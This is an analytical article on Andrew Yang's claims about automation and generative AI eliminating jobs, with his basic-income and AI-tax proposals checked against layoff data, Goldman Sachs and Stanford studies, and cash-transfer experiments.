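# Andrew Yang on generative AI, jobs and AI risk since 2022

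## What did Yang argue about automation before ChatGPT, and what did he change afterwards?

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur and author who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, warning that machines were about to take millions of American jobs. He started out as a corporate lawyer in 1999 and later founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that places young graduates in urban startups to help local economies. Kirkus Reviews compares the nonprofit to the Peace Corps in its review of Yang's book *The War on Normal People*, which came out in April 2018 and became the basis of his campaign. After the race he left the Democratic Party and co-founded the Forward Party, which wants open primaries and ranked-choice voting. He now runs Noble Mobile, a phone company that pays its customers to use their phones less.

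Yang took the central idea of his presidential campaign, a universal basic income (UBI), from the union leader Andy Stern. A UBI is a regular cash payment to every adult with no work requirement or means test. In Seattle magazine's interview *Andrew Yang* (2026), Yang recalled reading a book by Stern, who had led one of the country's largest unions and expected technology to eliminate his own members' jobs. Stern proposed a UBI as the remedy and urged someone to run for president on it. When Yang learned over lunch with Stern in 2017 that nobody had taken up the idea, he did so himself.

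### The argument of 2018 to 2020

In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), Yang said that American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million to 12 million between 2000 and 2015, and he blamed automation for 80 percent of the loss. He also blamed automation for Donald Trump's victory in 2016, because the jobs had disappeared from the states that decided the election.

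Yang expected jobs to shrink in all five of the country's largest occupational groups, which were clerical work (including call centers), retail, food service, truck driving and manufacturing. Together they employed about half the workforce. He gave Big Think a rough order for the losses, starting with retail, call-center and fast-food workers, then truck drivers, "and then even" bookkeepers, accountants, insurance agents and lawyers.

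Truckers were Yang's favorite example of workers threatened by automation. There were 3.5 million of them, 94 percent were male, and their average age was 49. He put the financial incentive to automate their work at $168 billion a year, and he pictured ex-drivers blocking highways with their own trucks. He told The New York Times, "All you need is self-driving cars to destabilize society," a remark that opens Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*.

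The campaign put a number and a date on job losses from automation, though not very carefully. Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, a page of questions and answers on the campaign site, says in one passage that a third of American workers "are at risk" of losing their jobs to technology within 12 years, and in another that experts predict a third will lose them. These are different claims, because a job can be exposed to automation for decades without disappearing.

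Politicians usually said that workers displaced by automation should retrain, which Yang thought was hopeless. His campaign cited Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for displaced manufacturing workers, in which only 37 percent of participants were working in the field they had trained for. In Michigan's No Worker Left Behind program, a third of participants remained unemployed, against 40 percent of similar workers who had not enrolled. That gap of about seven points is a small benefit, so the Michigan figures support Yang's view less than he thought. Yang also argued that many of the workers at risk were middle-aged and in poor health, that employers would prefer younger people, and that the jobs workers trained for might be automated before they finished.

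Yang reasoned that if new jobs came too slowly and retraining failed, people would need income that did not depend on a job. Giving it to everyone would avoid the cost of deciding who qualified and the stigma of asking. He denied that the money would replace work, since $1,000 a month comes to about $6 an hour. He hoped it would let more people do useful things that pay badly or not at all, such as raising children, coaching and caring for elderly parents.

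### The Freedom Dividend and the tax behind it

Yang's version of UBI, the Freedom Dividend, would give $1,000 a month to every citizen over 18, whatever they earned. People already on certain welfare benefits would choose between those benefits and the cash. Retirees would receive the cash in addition to their Social Security retirement payments.

Most of the new money was to come from a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), about half the average European rate. A VAT taxes each business on the difference between what it charges and what it pays its suppliers. Suppose a sawmill sells $60 of wood to a carpenter, who makes a table and sells it for $100. The sawmill owes $6, and the carpenter owes $4 on the $40 of value he added. The government collects $10, much of which may end up in the price of the table. Yang liked the tax because it is hard to dodge. A technology company can report no profit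 or move its profit abroad, and a self-driving truck pays no income tax, but a VAT still applies to the sale. To protect poorer shoppers, Yang2020's *Value-Added Tax* proposed a lower rate or an exemption for staples and a higher rate for luxuries. The campaign calculated that a person would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods before the VAT cancelled out the dividend.

The rest of the budget was less sound. Yang put the headline cost at about $2 trillion a year, but Pomerleau, a tax economist, multiplied $12,000 by 236 million adult citizens and got $2.8 trillion. In *Does Andrew Yang's “Freedom Dividend” Proposal Add Up?*, he estimated that the VAT and Yang's smaller taxes, on carbon, financial trades and high earners, would raise $1.3 trillion. That would cover a little less than half the dividend and leave a gap of roughly $1.5 trillion a year. To balance the budget, the payment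 would have to fall to $750 a month and the VAT rise to 22 percent.

Much of the disagreement is about growth. Yang expected people's spending of the dividend to enlarge the economy and bring in an extra $800 billion to $900 billion in revenue, a figure he derived from modeling by the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute. Pomerleau expected the taxes to discourage work and shrink output by 3 percent. Even if Yang's full growth figure is combined with the rest of Pomerleau's numbers, the dividend is still about $500 billion a year short. Yang also greatly overestimated the overlap with existing welfare. He counted more than $500 billion of current spending toward the cost, including disability insurance, but the campaign's own rules let people collect that insurance and the dividend together. Pomerleau put the real saving at $151 billion.

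### Weissmann's objection

The sharpest attack on Yang's argument concerned its starting point, the loss of factory jobs. At the Democratic debate of October 15, 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that bad trade policy was the main cause of lost jobs. Yang blamed automation instead, and the Associated Press sided with him in a fact check. Within days, Jordan Weissmann, who covered economics for Slate, disputed both Yang and the fact check in *Andrew Yang Is Full of It*. He argued that economists had not agreed that automation was the main cause, and that the evidence pointed more toward trade.

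Slashdot's *Is Andrew Yang Wrong About Robots Taking Our Jobs?* reprinted the core of Weissmann's case. Manufacturing employment had held steady for years, then dropped from more than 17 million in 2000 to under 14 million in 2007. The number of factories also fell by around 22 percent between 2000 and 2014, according to Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center. If machines had simply replaced assembly-line workers, the factories should have remained. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo could attribute only 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs to industrial robots since 1990. Other researchers had tied job losses to the American decision in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations. Weissmann's larger complaint was political: "By prophesying imaginary problems, you ignore the real ones."

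The New York Times columnist Paul Krugman also criticized the Freedom Dividend. He called it "an inadequate solution to an imaginary problem" and thought the payment fell far short of what a decent job pays.

Yang replied in the same newspaper that November, naming only Krugman and otherwise referring to "prominent media figures". In *Yes, robots are stealing your jobs*, Yang (2019) cited a study that attributed 88 percent of factory job losses between 2000 and 2010 to automation, then discussed the laid-off workers he had met in Detroit, St. Louis and elsewhere. He did not address the vanished factories or the robot estimates. *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019), from the Washington economic policy center CEPR, disputed the 88 percent figure on the grounds that the trade deficit had nearly doubled as a share of the economy in those same years, while manufacturing had lost very few jobs in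 the three decades before 2000.

Weissmann had the stronger argument about the history. Yang's side has some support, because industrial robots are only one kind of automation and a count of jobs lost to them leaves out software and ordinary machinery. Kurtzleben's *FACT CHECK* for NPR concluded that trade and automation cannot be fully separated and that Yang and Warren were each partly right. That is still much weaker than Yang's repeated claim of 80 or 88 percent. But an argument about why Ohio factories closed in 2003 cannot settle Yang's forecast of what software will do to offices in the 2020s. Weissmann was also making a forecast when he said that technology would probably not bring a wave of mass unemployment.

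### From truck drivers to coders

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced it to the general public. Yang told the business podcast Prof G Markets, in *The AI Job Crisis Andrew Yang Saw Coming* (2026), that trying ChatGPT was like a light going on for many people, and that he knew the flawed first version would improve very quickly. Generative AI is best at white-collar work, meaning office and professional work done mainly with information and often at a computer.

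During the campaign, Yang also warned about office jobs, posting a chapter of his book under the title "White Collar Jobs Will Disappear, Too". In it he argued that whether work was routine mattered more than whether it was office or manual work, and he cited a Federal Reserve count of 62 million routine jobs, about 44 percent of the total. He called routine office work "Intellectual Manual Labor", drawing on his months as a young lawyer finding and replacing terms in old contracts. His examples were systems each built for one task: a program that wrote company earnings previews for Forbes, another that read tumor scans, and document-review software that was about 85 percent accurate, compared with about 60 percent for human lawyers.

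The chapter deserves credit, but it differs from what Yang says now in two ways. Its list of threatened occupations includes doctors, accountants, artists and psychologists, but not programmers. Yang also relayed a neuroscientist's view that most AI at the time was superhuman at one task and worse than a two-year-old at everything else. On that view, automating each profession would need its own AI system, which helps explain why a candidate would worry first about cashiers and drivers.

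In a 2026 interview with the startup community South Park Commons, Yang admitted that he had been wrong about the order in which automation would affect jobs. According to the hosts' summary, *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, he had warned truck drivers and call-center workers when he should have warned management consultants, law school graduates and coders, and he now considers coders more at risk than truck drivers. The notes to the recording, *Andrew Yang*, describe white-collar workers as more exposed than he originally thought.

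Yang's test for a vulnerable job has also become broader. In 2018 he looked for routine work. In February 2026, after Anthropic released legal, financial and marketing plug-ins for Claude Cowork, he asked in *The End of the Office* how many roles consist of processing information and presenting it to a decision-maker. That covers a lot of work that would not usually have been called routine. He told readers who spend much of the day at a computer to take the threat very seriously, and singled out middle managers as the most vulnerable because they had become expensive. He still includes call-center workers, one of his original examples. Fortune (2026) quoted him that month naming them alongside marketers, coders, designers, lawyers and accountants.

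Yang still compares AI to factory automation. He told Prof G Markets that AI is to cubicles and office parks what robot arms were to factory floors. He treats the factory case as a settled precedent, but the comparison still has the weakness Weissmann found in 2019, because robot arms explain only part of what happened to those factories. Yang also still favors a UBI and still thinks it futile to retrain laid-off workers to compete with AI, though he makes an exception for skilled trades such as plumbing and electrical work.

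Yang concedes only that he got the order of automation wrong, and maintains that he got the direction right. In friendlier settings, he tends not to mention even that mistake. He told Seattle magazine that his 2020 campaign had centered on the argument that AI was going to take the jobs, although voters at the time heard at least as much about trucks and shopping malls. He added that the argument now "looks pretty good".

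### Where Yang publishes

Yang writes a newsletter, usually weekly, and has his own podcast. He told Seattle magazine that he appears on television regularly, and Crooked Media's *Andrew Yang Still Wants To Give You $1,000* (2026) lists a new book of essays and a part in a television game show. The newsletter is the best record of his views because it is dated and in his own words. He also advertises in it. *The End of the Office*, for example, ends with his book tour and an offer from Noble Mobile.

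One of the South Park Commons hosts was an early mentor of Yang's, and the Seattle magazine host introduced him as a good friend. But Scott Galloway of Prof G Markets told him flatly that he saw little evidence of AI destroying jobs. Yang responded by citing the falling labor force participation rate and the trouble computer science graduates were having finding jobs. Earlier in the episode, as in the newsletter, he had said that the chief executive of a publicly traded technology company planned to cut 15 percent of his workers, then another 20 percent, and then another 20 percent. Yang has not named the man or the company, so nobody else can check whether the cuts took place.

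## Which jobs does Yang say AI will eliminate, how soon, and does the evidence agree?

Yang's forecasts of job losses have grown larger and more specific since ChatGPT appeared. In *‘You can’t trust A.I.’* (2023), an April interview with Vanham for Fortune, he said AI could replace the 2 million Americans who work in call centers. He thought the next model, GPT-5, could make "a non-trivial amount of employment obsolete" and that millions of people could lose their jobs, but he set no date. He reasoned that companies exist to create value for shareholders, so they were "almost bound" to use AI wherever it did the work. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when American unemployment was a little over 4 percent.

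In June 2025, Yang applied the argument to the whole economy, writing in *The Future Economy* that about 44 percent of American jobs were routine and "could thus be theoretically automated away" (Yang, 2025). This is the Federal Reserve figure from his book, and it does not show how many workers employers will dismiss. Yang partly conceded this in the same newsletter, writing that some jobs, such as cleaning hotel rooms, would be too inconvenient to automate or not worth the trouble.

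Routine jobs are also not necessarily lost, because most jobs combine several tasks. Google's James Manyika has explained that a task is much easier to automate than a job, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has moved toward this view. Yang's newsletter cited Amodei's earlier warning that unemployment could reach 20 percent within a few years, and called him credible because he was also proposing a tax on AI. But claiming that AI can replace office workers also helps to advertise AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that by May 2026 Amodei was suggesting that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent.

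Yang turned the 44 percent into a forecast on CNN's *Smerconish* (2025) that November. He rejected a computer scientist's prediction that 99 percent of jobs would vanish within five years, but said that AI could eliminate 30 to 40 million. Market Realist's account of the interview, *Andrew Yang makes a 'catastrophic' prediction* (2025), gives no timeframe for that number, which is roughly half to two-thirds of the 62 million routine jobs in his book.

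### "The End of the Office"

In February 2026, Yang predicted in "The End of the Office" that automation would put millions of white-collar workers out of work in the next 12 to 18 months. He expected it to happen fast because companies compete for investors. In his account, investors reward a company that cuts staff, and its rivals follow because investors will punish them if they don't. He cites an unnamed investor, who advised selling any company that consists of "people sitting at a desk looking at a computer", and the plans of an unnamed chief executive, but he gives no data on how share prices respond to layoffs.

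The political writer Richard Hanania doubts that managers are so ruthless. He gives eight reasons, relayed by Lichtenberg, why a middle manager might keep employees even after AI can produce their reports. For example, managers like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and don't want to feel like bad guys. This is a fair point, but it may not save many jobs if senior executives order the cuts, and Yang expects middle managers to be among the first to lose their jobs.

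Yang usually names coders, lawyers and marketers as threatened, but he also includes consultants, analysts, researchers, financial forecasters and anyone else who goes to an office and looks at a computer. He expects companies to shrink whole departments to a few key employees working with AI. On the British podcast Triggernometry, in an interview aired on November 28, 2026, he added the creative professions, and said that AI influencers and movie actors would eventually replace human ones. International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026) also cites an analysis by the economist Joseph Politano, who linked the loss of 200,000 creative jobs over four years to the rise of generative AI. His analysis gives this part of Yang's forecast some numerical support, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the losses.

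Most of the essay forecasts five effects of the layoffs. The first is on the mid-career workers who lose their jobs, who would search for months and then take jobs that pay much less. A friend of Yang's who lost his job began volunteering at a nonprofit, which may now hire him for 80 percent less than he used to earn. Yang also suggests that homeowners in Silicon Valley or Westchester County consider selling before prices fall.

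He then expects personal bankruptcies to surge, because laid-off professionals still have mortgages. The layoffs would also hurt people who never worked in an office, such as dry cleaners with fewer shirts to wash and dog walkers whose clients now walk their own dogs. New graduates would find no jobs to pay off their loans, and dozens or perhaps hundreds of weaker colleges would close. Downtowns would empty. Office buildings are hard to turn into apartments because of their floor plans and plumbing, so cities would lose tax revenue and cut services.

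The fifth effect is anger. Yang thinks educated people who followed the rules and lost anyway will take it worse than most, and he calls this "an ingredient for revolt". He doubts politicians would stop the layoffs, since they did not do so for factory workers or journalists. In his interview with South Park Commons, he warned that the political violence and unrest Americans were already seeing were only the beginning.

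All five effects depend on layoffs happening at the scale Yang expects. A reader commenting under the essay asked who would buy $1,500 phones and streaming subscriptions if so many customers had lost their paychecks. Yang's dry cleaner example raises the same problem, because companies that cut staff also lose customers. He does not consider whether falling sales would eventually slow the layoffs.

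### How large the forecast is

The essay makes two separate forecasts. The 12-to-18-month timeline applies only to "millions" of workers. Yang also expects the country's 70 million white-collar jobs to fall by 20 to 50 percent "in the next several years", a loss of 14 million to 35 million jobs. The Scripps News headline, *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs*, uses the top of that range.

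The unnamed chief executive expected to make cuts of 15, 20 and 20 percent, two years apart, which together would come close to the top of the range. If each cut applies to the remaining staff, the total reduction is about 46 percent, and if each applies to the original staff, it is 55 percent. Either way, the plan takes four years, and only the first 15 percent falls within Yang's 12 to 18 months.

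By the time of the Triggernometry interview, Yang was describing more than one chief executive who planned to cut half their staff in three years. Their plans are as hard to check as the first man's, and nobody can tell how many other executives told Yang they had no such plans. He gets much of his information from what people tell him. In *The Future Economy* he was "totally confident" about what was coming because of conversations with friends, including a founder who was considering replacing 2,000 customer service workers. In 2026, according to The American Bazaar, he returned from an AI conference repeating a prediction that the next six months would outstrip the last ten years. People who build AI may well see changes early, but they are not a representative sample of employers.

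Goldman Sachs also expects large job losses. In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of the jobs that generative AI could displace to more than 9 percent of the American total, or about 15 million (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026). That is near the bottom of Yang's range. But Goldman is counting people who leave their current jobs at some point during a long transition, many of whom would find new ones, whereas Yang expects the total number of white-collar jobs to shrink.

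Goldman also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit especially hard, including typists, file clerks, travel agents and photo processors. Employment in them fell by an average of about 25 percent over five years, according to 赵's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. Photo processing lost the most, nearly 60 percent. At the low end of Yang's range, office work as a whole would shrink almost as fast as those occupations did, and at the high end about twice as fast. Generative AI may affect a much wider range of jobs than digital photography did, but the past record shows no decline nearly this fast across so large a part of the workforce.

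### What the layoff counts show

So far, companies have blamed AI for very few layoffs. Scripps News reported that JPMorgan Chase counted 55,000 in 2025, out of more than 1.2 million announced job cuts. Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'* (2026) puts those 55,000 at roughly 0.03 percent of total employment. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is 1.5 percent of 14 million, the low end of Yang's range.

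Yang reasonably objects that a vacancy nobody fills never appears in these counts as a layoff. "The easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet," he told Prof G Markets. Lichtenberg makes the same criticism of the 208,000 figure, which covers only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Hiring is weak. American employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, a rate of 3.4 percent, and AI's effects on workers have shown up more in hiring than in layoffs.

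But slow hiring does not explain the gap between Yang's prediction and the evidence. Goldman has also modeled AI's effect on the number of jobs, which should include the ones employers never filled, and in June it put the net loss at about 11,000 a month in the affected industries. Over 18 months that would come to around 200,000. "Millions" means at least 2 million, ten times as many. In 17 of the 25 occupations in the bank's study of past technology, jobs disappeared mainly because more people left or lost them, and slower hiring mattered less. If AI follows that pattern, losses as large as Yang predicts should eventually show up in layoffs.

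The layoff counts may also be too high because of AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as weak sales or earlier overhiring. Yang accepts that this happens but says AI is also really replacing workers, and both can be true. His own theory helps explain AI washing, because if investors reward companies for replacing people with software, executives have a reason to describe ordinary cuts that way. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes that evidence of productivity gains from generative AI at work is still scarce, which makes it harder to take companies at their word. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, has suggested that companies' heavy spending on AI may be taking the money for some jobs even where AI does not take over the work.

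According to Challenger, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. If companies were racing to copy one another's cuts, one would expect the number to have kept rising. AI did not get worse over those five months, so the fall probably has a lot to do with how companies choose to explain their layoffs.

The wider labor market shows no wave of unemployed office workers either. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0 percent, and new claims for unemployment benefits had recently averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series. But payrolls fell by 6,000 in November and hiring stalled (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Unemployment fell partly because people stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1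 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

Yang has pointed to falling labor force participation as a sign of AI's effects, and discouraged office workers could explain some of the decline. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the workforce, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributes. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the same report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one.

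The evidence has moved somewhat in Yang's direction during 2026. Goldman says AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. Yang named these occupations, and his 2023 list included customer service. In August the bank said the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but Wilkins reports that by late October a Goldman memo described a visible impact in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well. AI has also created work, mostly in building data centers. Goldman estimates that data center construction jobs are 319,000 above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketers are likely to take them.

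### Young workers and graduates

The evidence best supports Yang's forecast for people at the start of their careers. In August 2025 he went on CNN (2025) to discuss a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and accounting, while it had risen for other age groups in the same jobs. The study put truck drivers, Yang's favorite example in 2020, among the least exposed. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and compared workers within the same firms, which removes much of the effect of tech companies undoing their pandemic hiring at the time. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Stanford's August 2026 update put employment in the group about 19 percent below the expected level.

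Other economists have looked at the whole workforce and found little effect from AI. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Both sets of findings can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the labor force, so even a fall of 19 percent among them barely moves the national totals. Such a fall is serious for those workers but amounts to far fewer than 14 million lost jobs.

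Yang's own figures on graduates are weaker evidence than the Stanford study. "The End of the Office" says that the share of seniors who find a job in their field has dropped to 30 percent and that "up to 52%" of recent graduates are underemployed, meaning they work in jobs that don't require a degree. Yang names no source for either number. The 30 percent matches a 2025 survey by the education company Cengage, which found that 30 percent of that year's graduates had a job in their field, compared with 41 percent of the class of 2024. That is a real drop, but it comes from a company's poll, and the 2025 graduates had had less time to look for work when they were surveyed.

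Yang's 52 percent figure matches a February 2024 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the Strada Education Foundation, which measured graduates a year after they left college. They had graduated by early 2023, so generative AI can hardly explain why they were underemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using a different method, put the rate for recent graduates at a little over 40 percent in 2025. Many American graduates already worked in jobs that did not need a degree before ChatGPT existed. AI may be making this worse, but Yang's figure doesn't show that it is.

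The Stanford results are also hard to reconcile with his claim that mid-career workers would go first and "in droves", since employment had been growing among older workers in the exposed jobs. He may be closer to the truth about those who do lose their jobs. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Goldman found that AI layoffs were hurting workers aged 35 and older the most, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. So far AI seems to be keeping young people out of office jobs more than it is displacing older workers.

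### When the forecast falls due

Yang's February 2026 forecast cannot be judged yet, because the twelve to eighteen months he gave end between February and August 2027. Judging it will be hard even then, because he never said how to count the job losses. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so "millions" of workers lose their jobs every few months even without AI. The forecast is therefore only meaningful if the losses are "due to AI", and companies' own explanations are a poor guide to that. A large fall in the number of white-collar jobs, especially in the occupations he named, would be better evidence.

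Even forecasters who expect heavy job losses expect them later than Yang does. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's economists found companies tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Routine jobs disappeared during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. A recession in early 2027 could therefore bring the layoffs Yang predicts quickly. But Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027, and it expects layoffs and hiring to both stay low for about another year before AI has a larger effect.

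## What does Yang want done for people who lose work to AI?

Yang's main remedy is still a universal basic income, though in 2026 he suggested a larger payment and a new way to fund it. He has also backed hiring subsidies, cash for families and gifts from billionaires. His recent proposals are much less detailed than his 2020 platform, which specified an amount, rules on who qualified and a list of taxes.

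### Cash payments

On March 7, 2026, Yang told the technology podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that $1,000 a month was now "probably a bit low" and that people might need twice as much. He based this on a poverty level of around $25,000 a person. The official poverty line for someone living alone is about $16,000, and $25,000 is closer to the line for a family of three. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since early 2020, which is a better reason to raise the payment but doesn't justify doubling it.

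He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that the government would act, and expected rich donors to go first, each paying people in their own region. As a model he cited a gift of about $6 billion, or roughly $250 a child, from Michael Dell and his wife. Yang said it went to generally poor children in the Texas area, but the gift was national and went into investment accounts, so it is a poor precedent for a regional income. He imagined other donors giving $100 million or $500 million. A gift of $500 million would pay about 42,000 people $1,000 a month for one year.

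In April, on Prof G Markets, Yang proposed an "AI dividend" to help workers of any age change jobs, fields or regions, but did not say how large it would be. He also wanted a tax break or matching payment for employers who hire young people, and said he had advised policymakers on the idea without result. The incentive would help young workers, who have had the clearest losses so far, but employers would also collect it for graduates they meant to hire anyway. Scott Galloway objected that it would exclude a 35-year-old single mother looking for her first job. Yang did not dispute that political problem, and said it was why he liked universal benefits.

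According to the episode's summary, Yang also favors a negative income tax, in which the government pays people whose earnings fall below a set level and reduces the payment as they earn more. This would address Galloway's complaint that a UBI sends money to people who don't need it. The discussion also covered child tax credits, which cut parents' taxes by a fixed amount per child. A larger credit would help parents with no income only if they could collect it as cash, and it would not help childless graduates.

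Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026) reported another proposed payment in August, $15,000 for families. The cost depends on who counts as a family and how often the money comes. A yearly payment would cost about $2 trillion a year if it went to all of the roughly 135 million US households, or about $500 billion if it went only to the roughly 33 million families with children at home. Either way, a couple would get less than the $24,000 a year that two Freedom Dividends would bring.

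### Taxing AI instead of wages

Within days of the Moonshots episode, CNBC's Becky Quick asked Yang what the country should do about AI layoffs. He answered that "we generally tax things we want less of," so the government should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. Yang recounted the exchange the following week in his newsletter post *Tax the Bots* and added that the money could fund a UBI, among other things.

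An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year also owes $4,590 in payroll tax, but doesn't owe that tax if software does the job. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, calls this "functionally a tax break" for automation. The argument is strongest for the employer's payroll tax, which adds directly to the cost of hiring. Income tax has a weaker effect, because it makes workers more expensive only if they can demand higher pay to compensate. Yang spoke of "labor" in general and did not distinguish between the two taxes.

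The tax difference is also small compared with the difference in cost. Suppose an AI service costing $5,000 a year could fully replace the $60,000 employee. A 3 percent tax would add $150 to its price, and abolishing the employer's payroll tax would make the employee $4,590 cheaper. The company would still save almost $55,000 by switching. Tax changes of this size would mainly save jobs in which people and software cost nearly the same.

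Yang has backed a specific rate for only one kind of AI tax, a tax on revenue. He supports the "token tax" proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which would take 3 percent of an AI company's revenue. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and AI companies often bill by them. Yang told Prof G Markets that 3 percent was too low but a start.

A tax on revenue reaches companies that report no profit, as the VAT in Yang's 2020 plan would have. Another reason not to tax profits, according to an interviewee on TaxProf Blog, is that they may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI itself should raise more as unemployment grows. Governments could also tax computing power by counting chips or measuring electricity use, but a cancer laboratory would then pay the same rate as a company replacing its accountants with AI.

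Taxing each use of AI is harder. Zak Kidd, who founded the AI company AskHumans, argues that it is hard to separate the software's work from the employee's. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'* (Angelo, 2026) describes Kidd's alternative, a fee on each task that a humanoid robot takes over from a person. In Kidd's example, a hotel replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot, pays the fee and still saves money. Casar would avoid the measurement problem by taxing the companies that sell AI, with a higher rate on AI used by big corporations. But a business that runs a free, downloadable model on its own computers would escape the tax because it doesn't buy from an AI company.

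Yang wants the tax both to preserve millions of jobs and to raise a lot of money, but these aims conflict. The tax will save many jobs only if it is high enough to make companies buy less AI, which will reduce the amount the government collects.

He also argued in the newsletter that the tax should be easy to pass, since "at least one of the companies is literally asking for it." But Galloway said on Prof G Markets that technology executives ask for taxes and regulation and then send lawyers to block them. Yang agreed that it is easy to say "tax me" when you know it won't happen.

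### What a basic income would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, a quarter more than the $2.6 trillion that Angelo says the individual income tax raised in 2025. Limiting the payment to citizens, as Yang did in 2020, would lower the cost to a little under $3 trillion. Paying all adults the $2,000 a month that Yang now thinks people may need would cost about $6.5 trillion a year.

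Ending the income tax would widen the gap. The government would have to find $3.24 trillion for the payments and replace $2.6 trillion in lost revenue. The total, $5.84 trillion, is more than all federal revenue in 2025, since the income tax supplied over half of that revenue. Abolishing payroll taxes too would leave Social Security and much of Medicare without their main source of money. The investor Vinod Khosla would exempt only people earning less than $100,000 from the income tax. They pay about 15 percent of it, so the exemption would cost around $390 billion a year.

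The token tax would cover very little of these sums. For a 3 percent tax to fund a $1,000-a-month UBI, AI companies would need $108 trillion in annual revenue, more than three times the size of the American economy. Yang says the tax could raise "billions very quickly," which is plausible, but each billion comes to less than $4 per adult.

Yang's 2020 plan promised $1,000 a month, far more than even a much more radical plan would pay. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies. According to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026), the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5 percent of it would give everyone about $1,000 a year.

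Supporters of a UBI point to welfare savings and new taxes as offsets to its cost. In *There is no policy proposal more progressive than Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend*, Santens lists programs that people would leave to take the cash, including food stamps and Supplemental Security Income. Unemployment insurance and housing assistance would continue. Pomerleau estimated that the welfare savings and new taxes in the 2020 plan would total about $1.45 trillion. The economy has since grown by more than 40 percent in dollar terms, so the same measures might bring in $2 trillion now, which is still over $1 trillion short of the cost.

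The best defense of the cost is that $3.24 trillion overstates it. If a lawyer receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax, the government loses nothing. This is a good answer to people who object to sending checks to the rich, but it requires a tax that takes the money back, most obviously the income tax. If Yang abolished that tax, he would need another way to recover the money from people who kept their high salaries.

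### What cash experiments show

American cities have tried guaranteed payments on a small scale. Smith (2026) writes in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* that Michael Tubbs, as mayor of Stockton, California, oversaw a program that paid more than 100 low-income residents for two years. Cities in 35 states later started similar programs, and Republicans then tried to ban them.

A larger experiment by the nonprofit OpenResearch, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, tested the $1,000 a month Yang campaigned on. Starting in late 2020, it gave that amount for three years to 1,000 people chosen at random, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were 21 to 40 when they enrolled, and had an average household income of about $30,000.

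Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labor force participation rate was 2 percentage points lower. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent much of the extra time on leisure.

These results partly counter the argument of one of the Moonshots hosts, who said COVID showed that people quickly lose motivation when the government pays them not to work. Most participants in the experiment kept working. Unlike unemployment benefits, a UBI also continues when someone takes a job. But the researchers found no improvement in job quality and no significant increase in education or training, although younger participants may have studied more. Those findings weaken Yang's claim to Prof G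 Markets that an AI dividend would "100%" help people make successful transitions.

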